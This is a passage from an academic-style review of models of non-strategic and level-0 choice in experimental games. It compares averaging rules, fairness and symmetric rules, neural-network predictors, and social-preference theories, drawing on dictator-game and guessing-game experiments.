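One of the project's other experiments did not reproduce the advantage of the graded rules. It used games selected so that players at neighbouring levels would choose differently, whichever rule they started from. With 181 participants, no model did significantly better than any other, and the errors were the largest in the project. Chui suggests that games of this kind may need more participants. When the thesis pools these data with data from 303 people who played the same kind of games in a fixed order, the graded rules again give better estimates than the uniform start.

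## Are a player's own payoffs enough to explain non-strategic choice?

Wright and Leyton-Brown's searches consistently selected the best-case, worst-case and symmetric rules, which use only the player's own payoffs. This suggests a simpler theory, in which non-strategic players consider only what they themselves could earn.

### Averaging one's own payoffs

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, tested one version of this theory on games with three actions for each player. They predicted only which action people chose most often. Their first 86 games, all symmetric, came from six of the experiments that Wright and Leyton-Brown had pooled. The action with the highest average own payoff was the most common choice in 62 of these games (72%). Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and picking an equilibrium action at random was right 42%.

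Fudenberg and Liang call the averaging rule level 1, although it could equally describe level-0 players. When they fitted a cognitive hierarchy to the same games, higher levels did not help, because the best values of τ all gave the same predictions as averaging.

To find out what averaging missed, Fudenberg and Liang trained decision trees, which predict a choice through a series of yes-or-no questions about the actions, such as whether an action contains the largest total payoff. The trees were right in 77% of the games. In the 14 games where the trees were right and averaging was wrong, they noticed that people preferred an action with a slightly lower average but less variable payoffs. In one example from their working paper, 81% of people chose an action that paid 45, 50 or 21 (an average of 38.7), and only 13% chose one that paid 40, 100 or 0 (an average of 46.7).

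They therefore raised each payoff to a power α before averaging:

(1/m) · Σ u(a, b)^α,

where the sum runs over the other player's m actions. At α = 1 this is ordinary averaging. A lower α shrinks large payoffs more than small ones, as a dislike of risk would. The best-fitting α was 0.625, which gives the two actions above scores of 9.7 and 9.3 and so reverses their order. The adjusted rule was right in 79% of the games, slightly more than the trees.

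Fudenberg and Liang also created 200 games with random payoffs and recruited 550 people online to play 15 games each. Averaging predicted the most common choice in 87% of these games, and the risk-adjusted version in 92%. When online participants played the laboratory games, averaging was right only 68% of the time, so the change in participants does not explain the improvement. Random games are simpler, with fewer equilibria and more dominated actions.

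### Games where averaging fails

Fudenberg and Liang then looked for games in which their rule would fail. They trained decision trees on the laboratory and random games to predict how often people would choose the action with the highest risk-adjusted average. A computer generated symmetric games and kept those in which the predicted share was at most one half, until it had 200. People then made 40 choices in each game, and the rule predicted the most common choice only about 40% of the time.

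A different rule was right in 65% of the generated games. It selects the action that leads to the pure-strategy Nash equilibrium that both players prefer to all other such equilibria. If there is no such equilibrium, its choice is a guess.

The table compares the two most common choices in two of the laboratory games (Games 5 and 6) and one of the generated games (Game 7). Game 5 is the example above.

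| | Game 5 | Game 6 | Game 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common choice: own payoffs | 45, 50, 21 | 10, 90, 10 | 90, 30, 45 |
| Share of players | 81% | 62% | 72% |
| Second choice: own payoffs | 40, 100, 0 | 100, 5, 20 | 80, 55, 37 |
| Share of players | 13% | 38% | 28% |
| Highest average selects | Second | Second | Second |
| Highest risk-adjusted average (α = 0.625) selects | Most common | Second | Second |
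| Best-case rule selects | Second | Second | Most common |
| Worst-case rule selects | Most common | Most common | Second |
| Symmetric rule selects | Most common | Most common | Most common |

Risk aversion of this kind cannot explain Game 6. For every α between 0 and 1, the action that pays 100, 5 or 20 has the higher score, yet most people chose the other one. Of the five rules in the table, only the symmetric rule selects the most common choice in all three games. This does not show that it is the best rule in general, because averaging fails in all three.

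The symmetric rule uses only a player's own payoffs, but its success does not show that own payoffs are enough to explain non-strategic choice. In a symmetric game, the outcomes the rule compares give both players the same amount. For example, the 90s in Games 6 and 7 both come from outcomes that pay (90, 90). A player who wanted a good result for both people would therefore choose the same actions as one who used the symmetric rule.

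The difficulty applies to every symmetric game, because v(a, b) = u(b, a). A player's own payoff table therefore contains all of the other player's payoffs in a different order. Of Fudenberg and Liang's three sets of games, only the random games are not symmetric, and averaging worked best there.

Fudenberg and Liang also combined the risk-adjusted rule with the equilibrium rule, using features of each game to decide which to apply. The combination was right in 79% of the 486 games, compared with 68% for the risk-adjusted rule and 56% for the equilibrium rule alone. Most of the gain came from 116 games in which the equilibrium rule was right 72% of the time and the risk-adjusted rule 22%. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that predictions based on both players' payoffs point to strategic behaviour.

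In each of those 116 games, however, the equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoffs. Unless there are ties, the best-case rule therefore selects the equilibrium action using only the player's own payoffs. These games are evidence against averaging, but not against every own-payoff rule. Game 6 is stronger evidence against the best-case rule, because most people chose the action that could give both players 90 over one that could give them 100 themselves.

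### Letting a network learn the rule

A researcher who tests a few handwritten own-payoff rules may miss a better one. A neural network reduces this risk by learning its own rule for turning payoffs into choices. In *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, Hartford and colleagues reported that their network, GameNet, predicted choices significantly better than the best earlier model. But GameNet takes both players' payoffs as input and its level-0 rule can be strategic, so its accuracy does not show which payoffs a non-strategic player uses.

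A modeller can use ElementaryNet to test whether own payoffs are enough, because its level-0 component cannot represent strategic reasoning. Its outcome scores and flexible layers produce only the level-0 prediction, and QCH adds the higher levels, which use both players' original payoffs. The modeller can therefore restrict the score to own payoffs, leave the rest of the design unchanged and measure how much worse the predictions become.

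D'Eon and colleagues used 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies: the ten that Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled, Fudenberg and Liang's, and the experiment with hidden values by Chui and colleagues. The 8,250 choices from Fudenberg and Liang match their 200 random games, which averaged 41.25 choices each. More than half of the games therefore come from a set in which averaging one's own payoffs predicts choices very well, and the collection leaves out the games that Fudenberg and Liang generated to make this rule fail.

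D'Eon and colleagues trained each model on 60% of the games, used 20% to choose between settings, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for 50 random splits. The error in a game is

Σ [P(a) − q(a)]²,

where P(a) is the predicted share of players who choose action a, q(a) is the actual share, and the sum runs over all the actions. If a model predicts that 26% of people will choose Stag and 40% do, the error is 0.14² + 0.14², or about 0.04.

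This test is more demanding than predicting the most common choice. Suppose a model predicts shares of 40%, 30% and 30% when the actual shares are 95%, 5% and 0%. Fudenberg and Liang would count this as a correct prediction, but the squared error is 0.46.

Some splits happen to contain harder games than others, so D'Eon and colleagues compared models on the same split and calculated confidence intervals for the differences in error. The table shows how the models ranked.

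| Level-0 model | Payoffs available at level 0 | Higher levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | None | Yes | Baseline |
| ElementaryNet, own payoff | Own | Yes | Closer to the baseline than to the best model |
| ElementaryNet, four fixed scores | Own, other's, sum and difference, each used separately | Yes | Far better than own payoff, but not as good as one learned score |
| ElementaryNet, one learned score | A weighted sum of both | Yes | Best ElementaryNet model |
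| GameNet | Both, without restriction | Yes | No detectable difference from one learned score |
| ElementaryNet, learned score | A weighted sum of both | No | Significantly worse than the baseline |

Own payoffs were not enough in this test, even though the network could learn how to use them. D'Eon and colleagues conclude that people show rich non-strategic behaviour that a model cannot represent without the other player's payoffs.

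The last row of the table also rules out the opposite simplification, in which nobody reasons strategically. Without higher levels, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a uniform-start QCH, which has only two parameters. In a preprint, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) had found that the network could not match the uniform-start QCH without higher levels even with four scores, when a single score did not have to account for both self-interest and concern for the other player.

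In 2016, Hartford and colleagues found that GameNet worked best without its higher levels, but in the preprint, adding them substantially improved its predictions on the larger collection.

### Why own payoffs add so little

The poor result for own payoffs seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Liang's success with averaging. The two results are compatible because, in a hierarchy that starts from uniform random play, level-1 players already average their own payoffs.

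In the stag hunt, an own-payoff network can multiply each payoff by 0.25 and add up the results for each action, giving 2.5 for Stag and 3.5 for Hare. The exponential formula then gives Hare a probability of 73%. A level-1 player in QCH with a uniform start and λ at 0.5 chooses Hare with the same probability.

If people who look only at their own payoffs mostly average them, the own-payoff network can describe them at level 0, while the baseline already does so at level 1. The network's level 1 then responds to people who average, much as the baseline's level 2 does, so the two models differ mostly in how they label the levels. The comparison therefore measures what own payoffs contribute beyond averaging, for example through the best-case rule, and this contribution seems to be small.

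The own-payoff network also cannot use the symmetric rule because, like GameNet, it ignores the order in which the table lists the other player's actions. In the stag hunt, the hunter's own payoffs are 10 and 0 from Stag and 7 and 7 from Hare. If the two columns are swapped, Stag's payoffs become 0 and 10, but the network's prediction stays the same. The prediction therefore cannot depend on which column represents the same action as the row.

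D'Eon and colleagues list the symmetric rule among those that an own-payoff score can support. This is true of elementary models in general, because their second stage can be any function, but not of the layers d'Eon and colleagues used. Their test therefore left out the symmetric rule, even though it uses only own payoffs and predicted best on its own in Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2019 study.

A score that combines both payoffs can partly make up for this. In the stag hunt, the outcome (10, 10) has the highest total whatever the order of the columns, so a network that takes the sum as input can identify it. Some of the improvement from using the other player's payoffs might therefore come from recovering the symmetric rule rather than from people's interest in what the other player gets.

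Leaving out the symmetric rule can directly affect only the 115 symmetric games out of 366. Of these, 91 come from Wright and Leyton-Brown's collection and 24 from Chui and colleagues. The rule does not apply to the other 251 games, so comparing the own-payoff and learned-score models on those alone would show how much of the gap comes from the missing rule.

### What a combined score can do

It is not obvious why one learned score should predict better than four fixed ones, since the four include both players' payoffs, their sum and their difference. The main difference is when the model combines the payoffs. With four fixed scores, the network makes a separate prediction from each and then averages the predictions. With a learned score, it combines the payoffs first:

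s(a, b) = θ₁ · u(a, b) + θ₂ · v(a, b),

where the network estimates both weights, θ₁ and θ₂ (theta), from people's choices.

Suppose that a player chooses between three outcomes, and the other player has no influence on the result.

| | Payoffs | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Sum | Gap | Own plus half of other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 9, 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 11 |
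| Z | 6, 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 10 |

Y is the natural compromise for someone who cares about both players but more about themselves. Choosing it means giving up 1 point to provide the other player with 4. But Y doesn't come first on any of the four fixed scores. Own payoff favours X, the other three favour Z if a smaller gap is better, and scoring by the largest lead also favours X.

The problem remains when choices are graded. Suppose half of the weight goes to a prediction from own payoffs and half to one from the sum, each calculated using the exponential formula with a precision of 1. X and Z then get 37% each and Y only 27%. Applying the same formula to own payoff plus half of the other player's gives Y 58% and X and Z 21% each. A population in which many people make this compromise would therefore be easier to describe with one combined score than with a mixture of pure motives.

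D'Eon and colleagues draw the related conclusion that better handwritten rules might use more nuanced scores than welfare and fairness. But they do not report the weights the network learned, so we do not know whether the best score is mostly the player's own payoff with a small positive weight on the other player's, is close to the plain sum of the two, or even gives the other player's payoff a negative weight. The weights might also differ between splits of the data.

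The four-score model may have done worse simply because it has more parameters. Its layers combine the scores with the largest score in each row and in each column, in 50 different ways. That requires about 250 parameters for one score and about 1,000 for four. With only about 220 games to learn from in each split, the larger model could more easily fit chance patterns, although training penalises large weights to reduce this risk.

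The preprint gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. In it, d'Eon and colleagues found that four learned scores were only marginally better than four fixed ones, and concluded that the scores behind existing handwritten rules were already an excellent foundation. The table lists the main differences between the two sets of experiments.

| | Preprint | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scores | Four | One |
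| Hidden layers for each score | Two, with 10 units each | One, with 50 units, in the best model |
| Training, selection and test games | 80%, 10%, 10% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Random splits | 250 | 50 |
| Comparison | Average error of each model | Difference in error on the same split |

When both models had four scores, learning the weights made little difference. The learned model did clearly better only when d'Eon and colleagues compared one learned score with four fixed ones. Its advantage could come from the learned weights, from having fewer scores, or from both. Testing a model with one fixed score, such as the sum, would help to separate these explanations.

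The opponent-payoff rule remains almost as uncertain as before. D'Eon and colleagues tested the other player's payoff only as one of the four fixed scores, not alone, so the success of that set does not show that anyone chooses by looking only at what the other player could earn. The sum or the difference might account for all of the improvement over own payoffs.

The preprint also compared the networks with handwritten starting rules. The best QCH model with two such rules used fairness and the symmetric rule, the same pair that Wright and Leyton-Brown had found on fewer games. Adding more rules did not clearly help. ElementaryNet with one higher level predicted better than the two-rule model, so these two rules do not capture everything in non-strategic choice.

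### Could the missing ingredient be difficulty?

Each QCH model in these comparisons uses a single precision parameter, λ, for all games, although some games are harder to understand than others. If people choose more randomly in difficult games, a model with a fixed λ will make systematic errors, and a flexible starting rule might reduce those errors even if it does not describe how people think.

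Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, explored this possibility with the largest dataset of its kind. They generated 1,208 games with two actions for each player and collected choices for both roles, giving 2,416 decision problems. The 4,673 participants each made 20 choices without feedback, for a total of 93,460.

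Players in Zhu and colleagues' models care only about their own payoffs. The other player's payoffs matter because they help predict what that player will do. Zhu and colleagues compared each model with a neural network that predicted choices directly from the payoffs, without any theory of how people reason. A model's "completeness" is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieves. Nash equilibrium reached 22%, and a level-1 model with noise and risk aversion reached 82%.

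They then let a second kind of neural network set some of the model's parameters separately for each game. A level-2 model with risk aversion reached 96% when both the player's own noise and the noise they expected from the opponent could vary. Letting the level of reasoning vary as well raised this only to 97%. On this evidence, a model can come close to the best available predictions without assuming that players care about the other player's payoff.

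Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the games that went with a low fitted precision, to find out what made people's choices noisier. These included the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the equilibrium, how hard it was to trade off the actions, how much the payoffs varied, and inequality between the players. They combined the features into a complexity index.

In a new experiment with 500 other games, people took longer to choose in games with a higher index (correlation 0.23) and were less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). This supports reading the index as a measure of difficulty, since neither response times nor stated confidence was used to build it. The correlations are modest, though, so other factors may also affect the fitted noise.

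A player's own payoffs may not be enough, because generosity can look like noise in a model that leaves out concern for the other player. Suppose that one action pays (22, 1) and another pays (20, 30), whatever the other player does. If 60% of people choose the first and 40% the second, an own-payoff model needs a λ of only 0.2 to explain the split. Suppose that the second action instead pays (20, 1), and almost everyone chooses the first. The fitted λ becomes very large. The first game would then appear more confusing than the second, although people may have understood both. Inequality is one of the features in the complexity index, so this possibility deserves a direct test.

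Noise cannot make an action with a lower expected payoff more likely than one with a higher expected payoff, but generosity can. More noise can only bring their probabilities closer together. If most people chose a dominated action in some games, varying λ could not explain it.

Game 7 is a similar test without a dominated action. The action that pays 80, 55 or 37 has the highest average, so a level-1 player with a uniform start chooses it most often. If the opponent chooses it too, it pays 55, while the action that pays 90, 30 or 45 pays only 30. It therefore remains the most likely choice at every higher level, whatever the value of λ, and risk aversion only makes it more attractive. Yet 72% of people chose the action that pays 90, 30 or 45, which could pay both players 90. A best-case or symmetric start predicts this, because anyone who expects the other player to aim for 90 earns most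 by doing the same.

One game with 40 choices does not refute an account fitted to thousands of others, especially as Fudenberg and Liang generated it to be difficult for averaging. But it shows that variable noise cannot fully replace a better starting rule. Both explanations may be right, since a game could be easy partly because one outcome is clearly good for everyone.

D'Eon and colleagues suggest combining ElementaryNet's starting rule with precision that varies by game. Such a model could also test the own-payoff theory more fairly. If a learned score still predicted much better than own payoffs when both versions could adjust λ to each game, how hard the games are would not explain the gap. If the gap mostly disappeared, much of what looked like attention to the other player's payoffs would have come from using those payoffs to predict which games people find hard.

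## Is a fair or generous choice a starting rule or a preference?

In QCH, players above level 0 care only about their own payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown's fairness rule and d'Eon and colleagues' trained combined score both apply at level 0, so these models can represent concern for the other player only at that level. Someone who carefully predicts the opponent's move and also wants the opponent to do well can appear only as a level-0 player or as noise. The large weight on fairness might therefore reflect people's preferences rather than the starting point of their reasoning.

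### Four explanations of one choice

A player who chooses a fair or generous action may be following a level-0 rule of looking for such outcomes. Alternatively, the player may have a social preference, caring about the other player's payoff as well as their own, and may be responding to a belief about the other's move. Or the player may be using team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed. A team reasoner asks what the two players should do together, then plays their own part.

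A selfish player may also choose a fair action because they expect to earn more from it. This could explain equal offers in the ultimatum game, which Wright and Leyton-Brown cite in support of their fairness rule. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, report that most proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the money, that almost nobody offers less than 20%, and that responders often reject low offers. A selfish proposer who expects low offers to be rejected would also offer a substantial share. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of experiments on anonymous games, cites evidence that some of the generosity is altruistic and not strategic, so both motives may be involved.

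### Three models of social preferences

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike unequal payoffs. In a two-player game, an outcome that pays the chooser u and the other player v is worth

U = u − α · max(v − u, 0) − β · max(u − v, 0)

to the chooser. Here α (alpha) measures the dislike of being behind and β (beta) the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 but below 1. With β at 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β at 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. With α at 4, a player who is behind would give up a dollar to cost the other player $1.25.

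Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a more general formula:

U = (1 − ρ) · u + ρ · v when the chooser is ahead,

U = (1 − σ) · u + σ · v when the chooser is behind.

The weights ρ and σ can be positive or negative, and both fall if the other player has behaved badly. Fehr and Schmidt's model is the case where ρ = β and σ = −α.

| Preference | Weight on the other when ahead (ρ) | Weight on the other when behind (σ) |
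|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Zero | Zero |
| Inequity-averse | Positive | Negative |
| Social-welfare | Positive | Positive, but no larger than ρ |
| Competitive | Negative | Negative |

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, allows for people who like to see others lose. An outcome is worth u + θv, where the weight on the other player's payoff is

θ = (a + κ · a′) / (1 + κ).

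The player's own altruism, a, lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means spite. The term a′ is how altruistic the player believes the other to be, and κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, measures how much this belief matters. A player who meets a stranger in a one-shot game can only assume that the stranger is like the average person.

Levine found that κ could not be zero. If it were, responders' rejections of low offers in the ultimatum game would imply so much spite in the population that proposers, drawn from the same population, should have demanded much more than they did.

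### What a preference predicts in the five-action game

The table repeats the five-action game and shows how much three kinds of Row player value each outcome. The inequity-averse player has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the altruistic player has θ = 0.5, and the spiteful player has θ = −0.5. Each cell in the last three columns gives the value if Column plays L, followed by the value if Column plays R.

| | Payoffs after L | Payoffs after R | Inequity-averse | Altruistic | Spiteful |
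|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | 0, 2 | 7.75, −1 | 10.5, 1 | 9.5, −1 |
| B | 5, 3 | 4, 1 | 4.5, 3.25 | 6.5, 4.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| C | 1, 11 | 2, 0 | −4, 1.5 | 6.5, 2 | −4.5, 2 |
| D | 8, 6 | 3, 5 | 7.5, 2 | 11, 5.5 | 5, 0.5 |
| E | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, −0.5 | 4.5, 3 | 1.5, −1 |

A player with a preference weighs every outcome by its probability. A selfish player chooses B if L is less than 25% likely, D if it is between 25% and 60% likely, and A above that. The inequity-averse player switches from B to D at 29% and from D to A at 92%. The spiteful player never chooses D, and switches from B to A at 43%.

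The fairness rule selects E, however unlikely its equal outcome is. Bayer and Renou's Inequity Aversion type would never choose E, and neither would a player with any α and β that Fehr and Schmidt allow. If Column plays L, B is worth 5 − 2β and E is worth 3, so B is better whenever β is below 1. If Column plays R, B is worth 4 − 3β and E is worth 1 − 3α, so B is better by at least 3 points because α is at least as large as β. B is therefore better for Row whatever Row expects Column to play.

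The opponent-payoff rule selects C. If Row values outcomes at u + θv and is certain that Column will play L, C is worth 1 + 11θ and D is worth 8 + 6θ. C is then better only if θ is above 1.4, which means Row cares more about a stranger than about themselves. If Row thinks L is 80% likely, θ must be above 1.9. If Row thinks L is 50% likely or less, no θ is large enough, because D gives Column at least as much as C on average and also pays Row more.

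Levine's model rules this out because θ cannot reach 1. Charness and Rabin's model also rules it out under the limits they suggest. In their formula, C gives higher utility than D after L only if 10σ + 2ρ is above 7, but they keep ρ below 1 and consider it natural for σ to be at most one-half. Choices of C and E are therefore evidence of either a rule or error.

D is much less informative, because an altruistic player with θ between 0.4 and 1.4 and a player following the welfare rule both choose it whatever Column is likely to do.

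The two explanations can also lead a selfish opponent to different choices. A selfish Column who thinks that Row follows the fairness rule expects E and plays R. If Column instead thinks that Row is inequity-averse, with the values in the table, and that Row expects L and R to be equally likely, Column expects D and plays L.

### Reasoning as a team

Team reasoning is harder to distinguish from the welfare rule, but the stag hunt shows how it differs from a preference for a high total. A hunter who wants the highest total but expects the other to choose Hare should also choose Hare, since the total is then 14 instead of 7. A team reasoner with the same goal compares all four combinations and chooses Stag because the pair does best when both choose it.

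The welfare rule is based on the same calculation, so a team reasoner with this goal would also choose D in the five-action game. This kind of team reasoning counts as non-strategic under Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition, because it depends only on the sum of the payoffs in each outcome.

Team reasoners and level-0 players differ in how they respond to doubts about the other player. Bacharach's team reasoners allow for the chance that the other person is not thinking as a member of the team, and Sugden's do their part only if they have reason to expect the other to do the same. Evidence that the opponent is selfish should therefore change a team reasoner's choice but not a level-0 player's. To test this, an experiment would have to vary what players know about their opponents, since payoffs and choices alone cannot reveal the difference.

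### Choices that need no prediction

In a dictator game, one person decides what both people get. *Direct Tests* points out that beliefs about the other person's behaviour are irrelevant in such games, so the choices reveal motives without strategic reasoning. Charness and Rabin ran seven two-person dictator games with students in Barcelona and Berkeley. The table combines two that offered the same options and lists the chooser's payoff first.

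| Option 1 | Option 2 | Choices | Chose option 2 | Fairness rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 26 | 69% | Option 1 |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 80 | 49% | Option 1 |
| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 36 | 0% | Option 2 |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 36 | 33% | Option 2 |
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 22 | 73% | Option 2 |
| 800, 0 | 400, 400 | 32 | 22% | Option 2 |

The fairness rule matches only 36% of these 232 choices, fewer than a coin toss would. If ties count as half, the opponent-payoff rule matches 55%, the welfare rule 59% and the own-payoff rule 62%. The comparison puts the fairness rule at a disadvantage, because Charness and Rabin chose games that would expose the weaknesses of theories based on equality. But the rule still matches only 43% when choices that included an option leaving both people with nothing are excluded.

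Preferences fit better because they allow for trade-offs. Social-welfare preferences are compatible with 97% of the choices and inequity aversion with 75%. These figures overstate how well both theories predict, because each person can have any weights within the permitted range and some choices are compatible with a theory whichever option the person picks. Where a theory allows only one option, social-welfare preferences predict the choice correctly 87% of the time and inequity aversion 46%.

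The results also show how much people pay for equality. In two of the games, the chooser could sacrifice 100 to give the other person 400. When this made the payoffs equal, 73% did so, but only 33% did when it left them with less than the other person. A model with a single weight on a stranger's payoff, such as Levine's, predicts the same share in both games. One game took place in Berkeley and the other in Barcelona, so differences between the students may also have contributed to the gap. In the last game, choosing the equal split requires ρ to be at least one-half, and 78% of people kept the whole 800. Few people therefore seem to have a β close to 1, the value that would make E attractive.

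### Paying to harm someone

Many people reduce another person's payoff when doing so leaves their own unchanged. In the first game in the table, choosers got 400 either way, yet 31% denied the other person an extra 350. Envy could explain this, but not the results of another game, in which choosers again got 400 either way and could reduce the other person's payoff from 400 to 200. There, 35% chose the reduction, which made equal payoffs unequal. The other person had passed up an outcome that would have given the chooser 900, which suggests retaliation.

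Costly harm was much rarer. Nobody in the dictator games gave up 200 to take away the other person's 800. When the other person had first passed up a better outcome for the chooser, between 9% and 12% did so. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone with α above one-third would destroy the money in either situation, because the disadvantage of being 600 behind outweighs the 200. In Levine's model, anyone with θ below −0.25 would do so. The unprovoked choices therefore show no sign of strong spite or envy among these 36 students.

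In *Online Appendix for Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness describe an experiment in which 8 of 34 people lowered both payoffs to reduce inequality when they were behind, but they caution that the sample is small.

Generosity also depends on what the other person has done or might have done. Charness and Rabin turned the choice between (400, 400) and (400, 750) into a game in which the other person could first take 750 and leave the chooser with nothing. Without knowing the other person's decision, the chooser had to say what they would do if the other person passed up this option. Only 6% chose the equal split, compared with 31% in the dictator game. The fairness rule selects the equal split in both games, and a preference that depends only on the final payoffs predicts the same choice in both, so neither account is complete without some form of reciprocity.

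### Measuring preferences and beliefs in the same game

Dictator games show that people care about others, but they don't show how much this concern explains behaviour in strategic games. Bayer and Renou measured social preferences in a modified dictator game and applied them to other games. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, object that concern for others depends heavily on context, so it might not carry over from the dictator game to other games.

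The researchers instead measured preferences, beliefs and choices in the same games. A hundred students in Nottingham each played eight games with three actions and payoffs from £0 to £10. In each game, the students ranked all the payoff pairs, predicted how many of ten possible opponents would choose each action, and then chose their own action with their earlier answers still on the screen. When the ranking task determined payment, the researchers drew two pairs at random and paid both players the one the student had ranked higher. The ranking was therefore a series of dictator choices about the game's payoffs.

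Students ranked the same two pairs consistently across games 95% of the time. On average, an extra pound for the student improved a pair's rank by 0.65 places, and an extra pound of inequality worsened it by 0.11, so the average student would give up about 16p to reduce inequality by £1. Alempaki and colleagues classed 44 students as inequity-averse and 55 as selfish, and found nobody who preferred inequality. Even if those 44 accounted for the whole average, each would give up only about 37p, again well short of the £1 needed to make E attractive.

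The next table shows how often students chose a best response to their own stated beliefs. Random choice would achieve about 33%.

| Students | Judged by own payoffs | Judged by own rankings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 57% |
| Selfish | 55% | 55% |
| Inequity-averse | 54% | 61% |

Taking preferences into account helps for exactly the students who have them, which suggests that the rankings measured real preferences. But the inequity-averse students still failed to choose their best response 39% of the time. Allowing for risk aversion did not raise the 54% figure. Asking students for rankings and predictions did not seem to change how they played, since 94 others who only chose an action made similar choices.

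The calculation may underestimate the role of preferences. It treats the step from first to second place in a ranking as equal to the step from eighth to ninth, although a student might care much more about one than the other. A ranking of payoff pairs also leaves out any wish to reward or punish the opponent. Even so, a dislike of inequality probably explains only a small part of the choices that look like mistakes.

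That does not make the remaining choices evidence for a starting rule, because Alempaki and colleagues did not test whether the fairness or welfare rule predicted them. Some of these choices may be errors, since students were less likely to depart from a best response when doing so reduced their payoff more, as quantal best response assumes.

### How far the weight on fairness survives

A preference for equal payoffs could inflate the weight on the level-0 fairness rule. Suppose one action pays (5, 5) if the opponent plays L and (4, 4) if the opponent plays R, while another pays (6, 0) and (5, 0). An inequity-averse player with β at 0.25 values the second action at 4.5 and 3.75, so they choose the first whatever the opponent does. In QCH, every player above level 0 is more likely to choose the second. If many people choose the first, the model can explain this only by adding level-0 players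 who follow the fairness rule.

The same problem affects the networks. A level-1 player who expects a random opponent and values outcomes at u + θv chooses the action with the highest average score. ElementaryNet can reproduce this choice at level 0 with its learned combination of payoffs. The combined score's success is therefore good evidence that the other player's payoffs matter, but it cannot show whether players have formed a belief about the opponent.

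One result is weak evidence that a fair choice is a starting rule rather than a preference. If it were a preference, it should depend on the size of the payoff gap, yet the graded version of fairness did not improve the predictions. The evidence is weak because graded fairness uses only the smallest gap an action could produce, whereas a person with a preference would consider the gap in every outcome that might occur.

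*Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) cites several studies in which people who were generous in one economic game tended to be generous in others. This consistency makes random error an unlikely explanation for generosity, but it fits both a preference and a starting rule, because a person who always followed the same rule would be just as consistent.

The fairness weight is still a sign that QCH has to represent concern for the other player in some way, but it isn't a good estimate of how many people start by looking for equal payoffs. The dictator games make a rule based on equality alone look implausible, and the small improvement in Alempaki and colleagues' experiment makes it unlikely that inequity aversion can replace starting rules altogether.

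A researcher could test this by fitting QCH again with players above level 0 who maximise Charness and Rabin's utility instead of their own payoff. If the weight on fairness fell sharply, most of it had come from preferences. New games could also help by making players give up more of their own payoff for equality. If the second action in the example above paid (10, 0) and (9, 0), only someone with β above one-half could still prefer the first action, but the fairness rule would select it as before. Another test would replace the opponent with a computer whose earnings go to nobody. A player would then have no one to be fair to, but a rule that uses only the numbers in the table would make the same choice.

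## How many people stop at level 0?

A model that counts some generous but strategic players as level 0 will overestimate how many people play at that level. Many economists have assumed that the true number is close to zero. According to Wright and Leyton-Brown, the conventional wisdom in economics is that level-0 players exist only in the minds of higher-level players. They cite a 2007 paper on auctions by Crawford and Iriberri for this view.

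Crawford and Iriberri built this view into their model by fixing the share of level-0 players at zero, so their results cannot test it. Researchers who estimated the share from early experiments mostly found it was low. In their 2017 comparison, Wright and Leyton-Brown list 0% for Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiment, 17% for the same pair's 1995 experiment, and 6% to 16% for a 2001 study by Haruvy, Stahl and Wilson. The 1994 estimate is weak evidence because the experiment was small and the published shares of the levels add up to more than 100%.

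All these figures come from choices alone. Someone who names 33 in the guessing game may have worked out a reply to 50 or picked a number blindly, so two groups of researchers looked for more direct evidence of how people reach their numbers.

### Arguments written to a teammate

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, had people play the two-thirds guessing game in teams of two. Before seeing anything from their teammate, each player suggested a number and wrote a message to persuade the teammate. After exchanging messages, both gave a final number. The computer picked one as the team's choice, and the players shared any winnings equally. A message was the only way to influence the teammate, so players had an incentive to explain their reasoning.

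Research assistants then recorded the lowest level that fitted each message and the highest level that fitted both the message and the suggested number. A player who argues for a lucky number is at level 0. A player who argues that the team should name 33 because most people will name about 50 is at level 1, and has also revealed a belief that level-0 players name about 50.

Burchardi and Penczynski estimated that about a third of their participants played non-strategically. Wright and Leyton-Brown report this share as 20% to 42% based on the participants' messages, and 37% based on a level-k model fitted to their choices.

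Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, repeated the experiment with 72 students at the University of Virginia. They found fewer level-0 players, 11 of the 72 (15%). The table compares the two experiments. It counts people as clearly at level 0 only if their lowest and highest levels were both zero.

| | Original | Replication |
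|---|---|---|
| People clearly at level 0 | 17 | 11 |
| Their average suggestion | 62.4 | 49.8 |
| p-value for a test of uniform play | 0.021 | 0.332 |
| People who revealed a belief about level 0 | 36 | 35 |
| Average belief | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Beliefs of exactly 50 | 58% | 37% |

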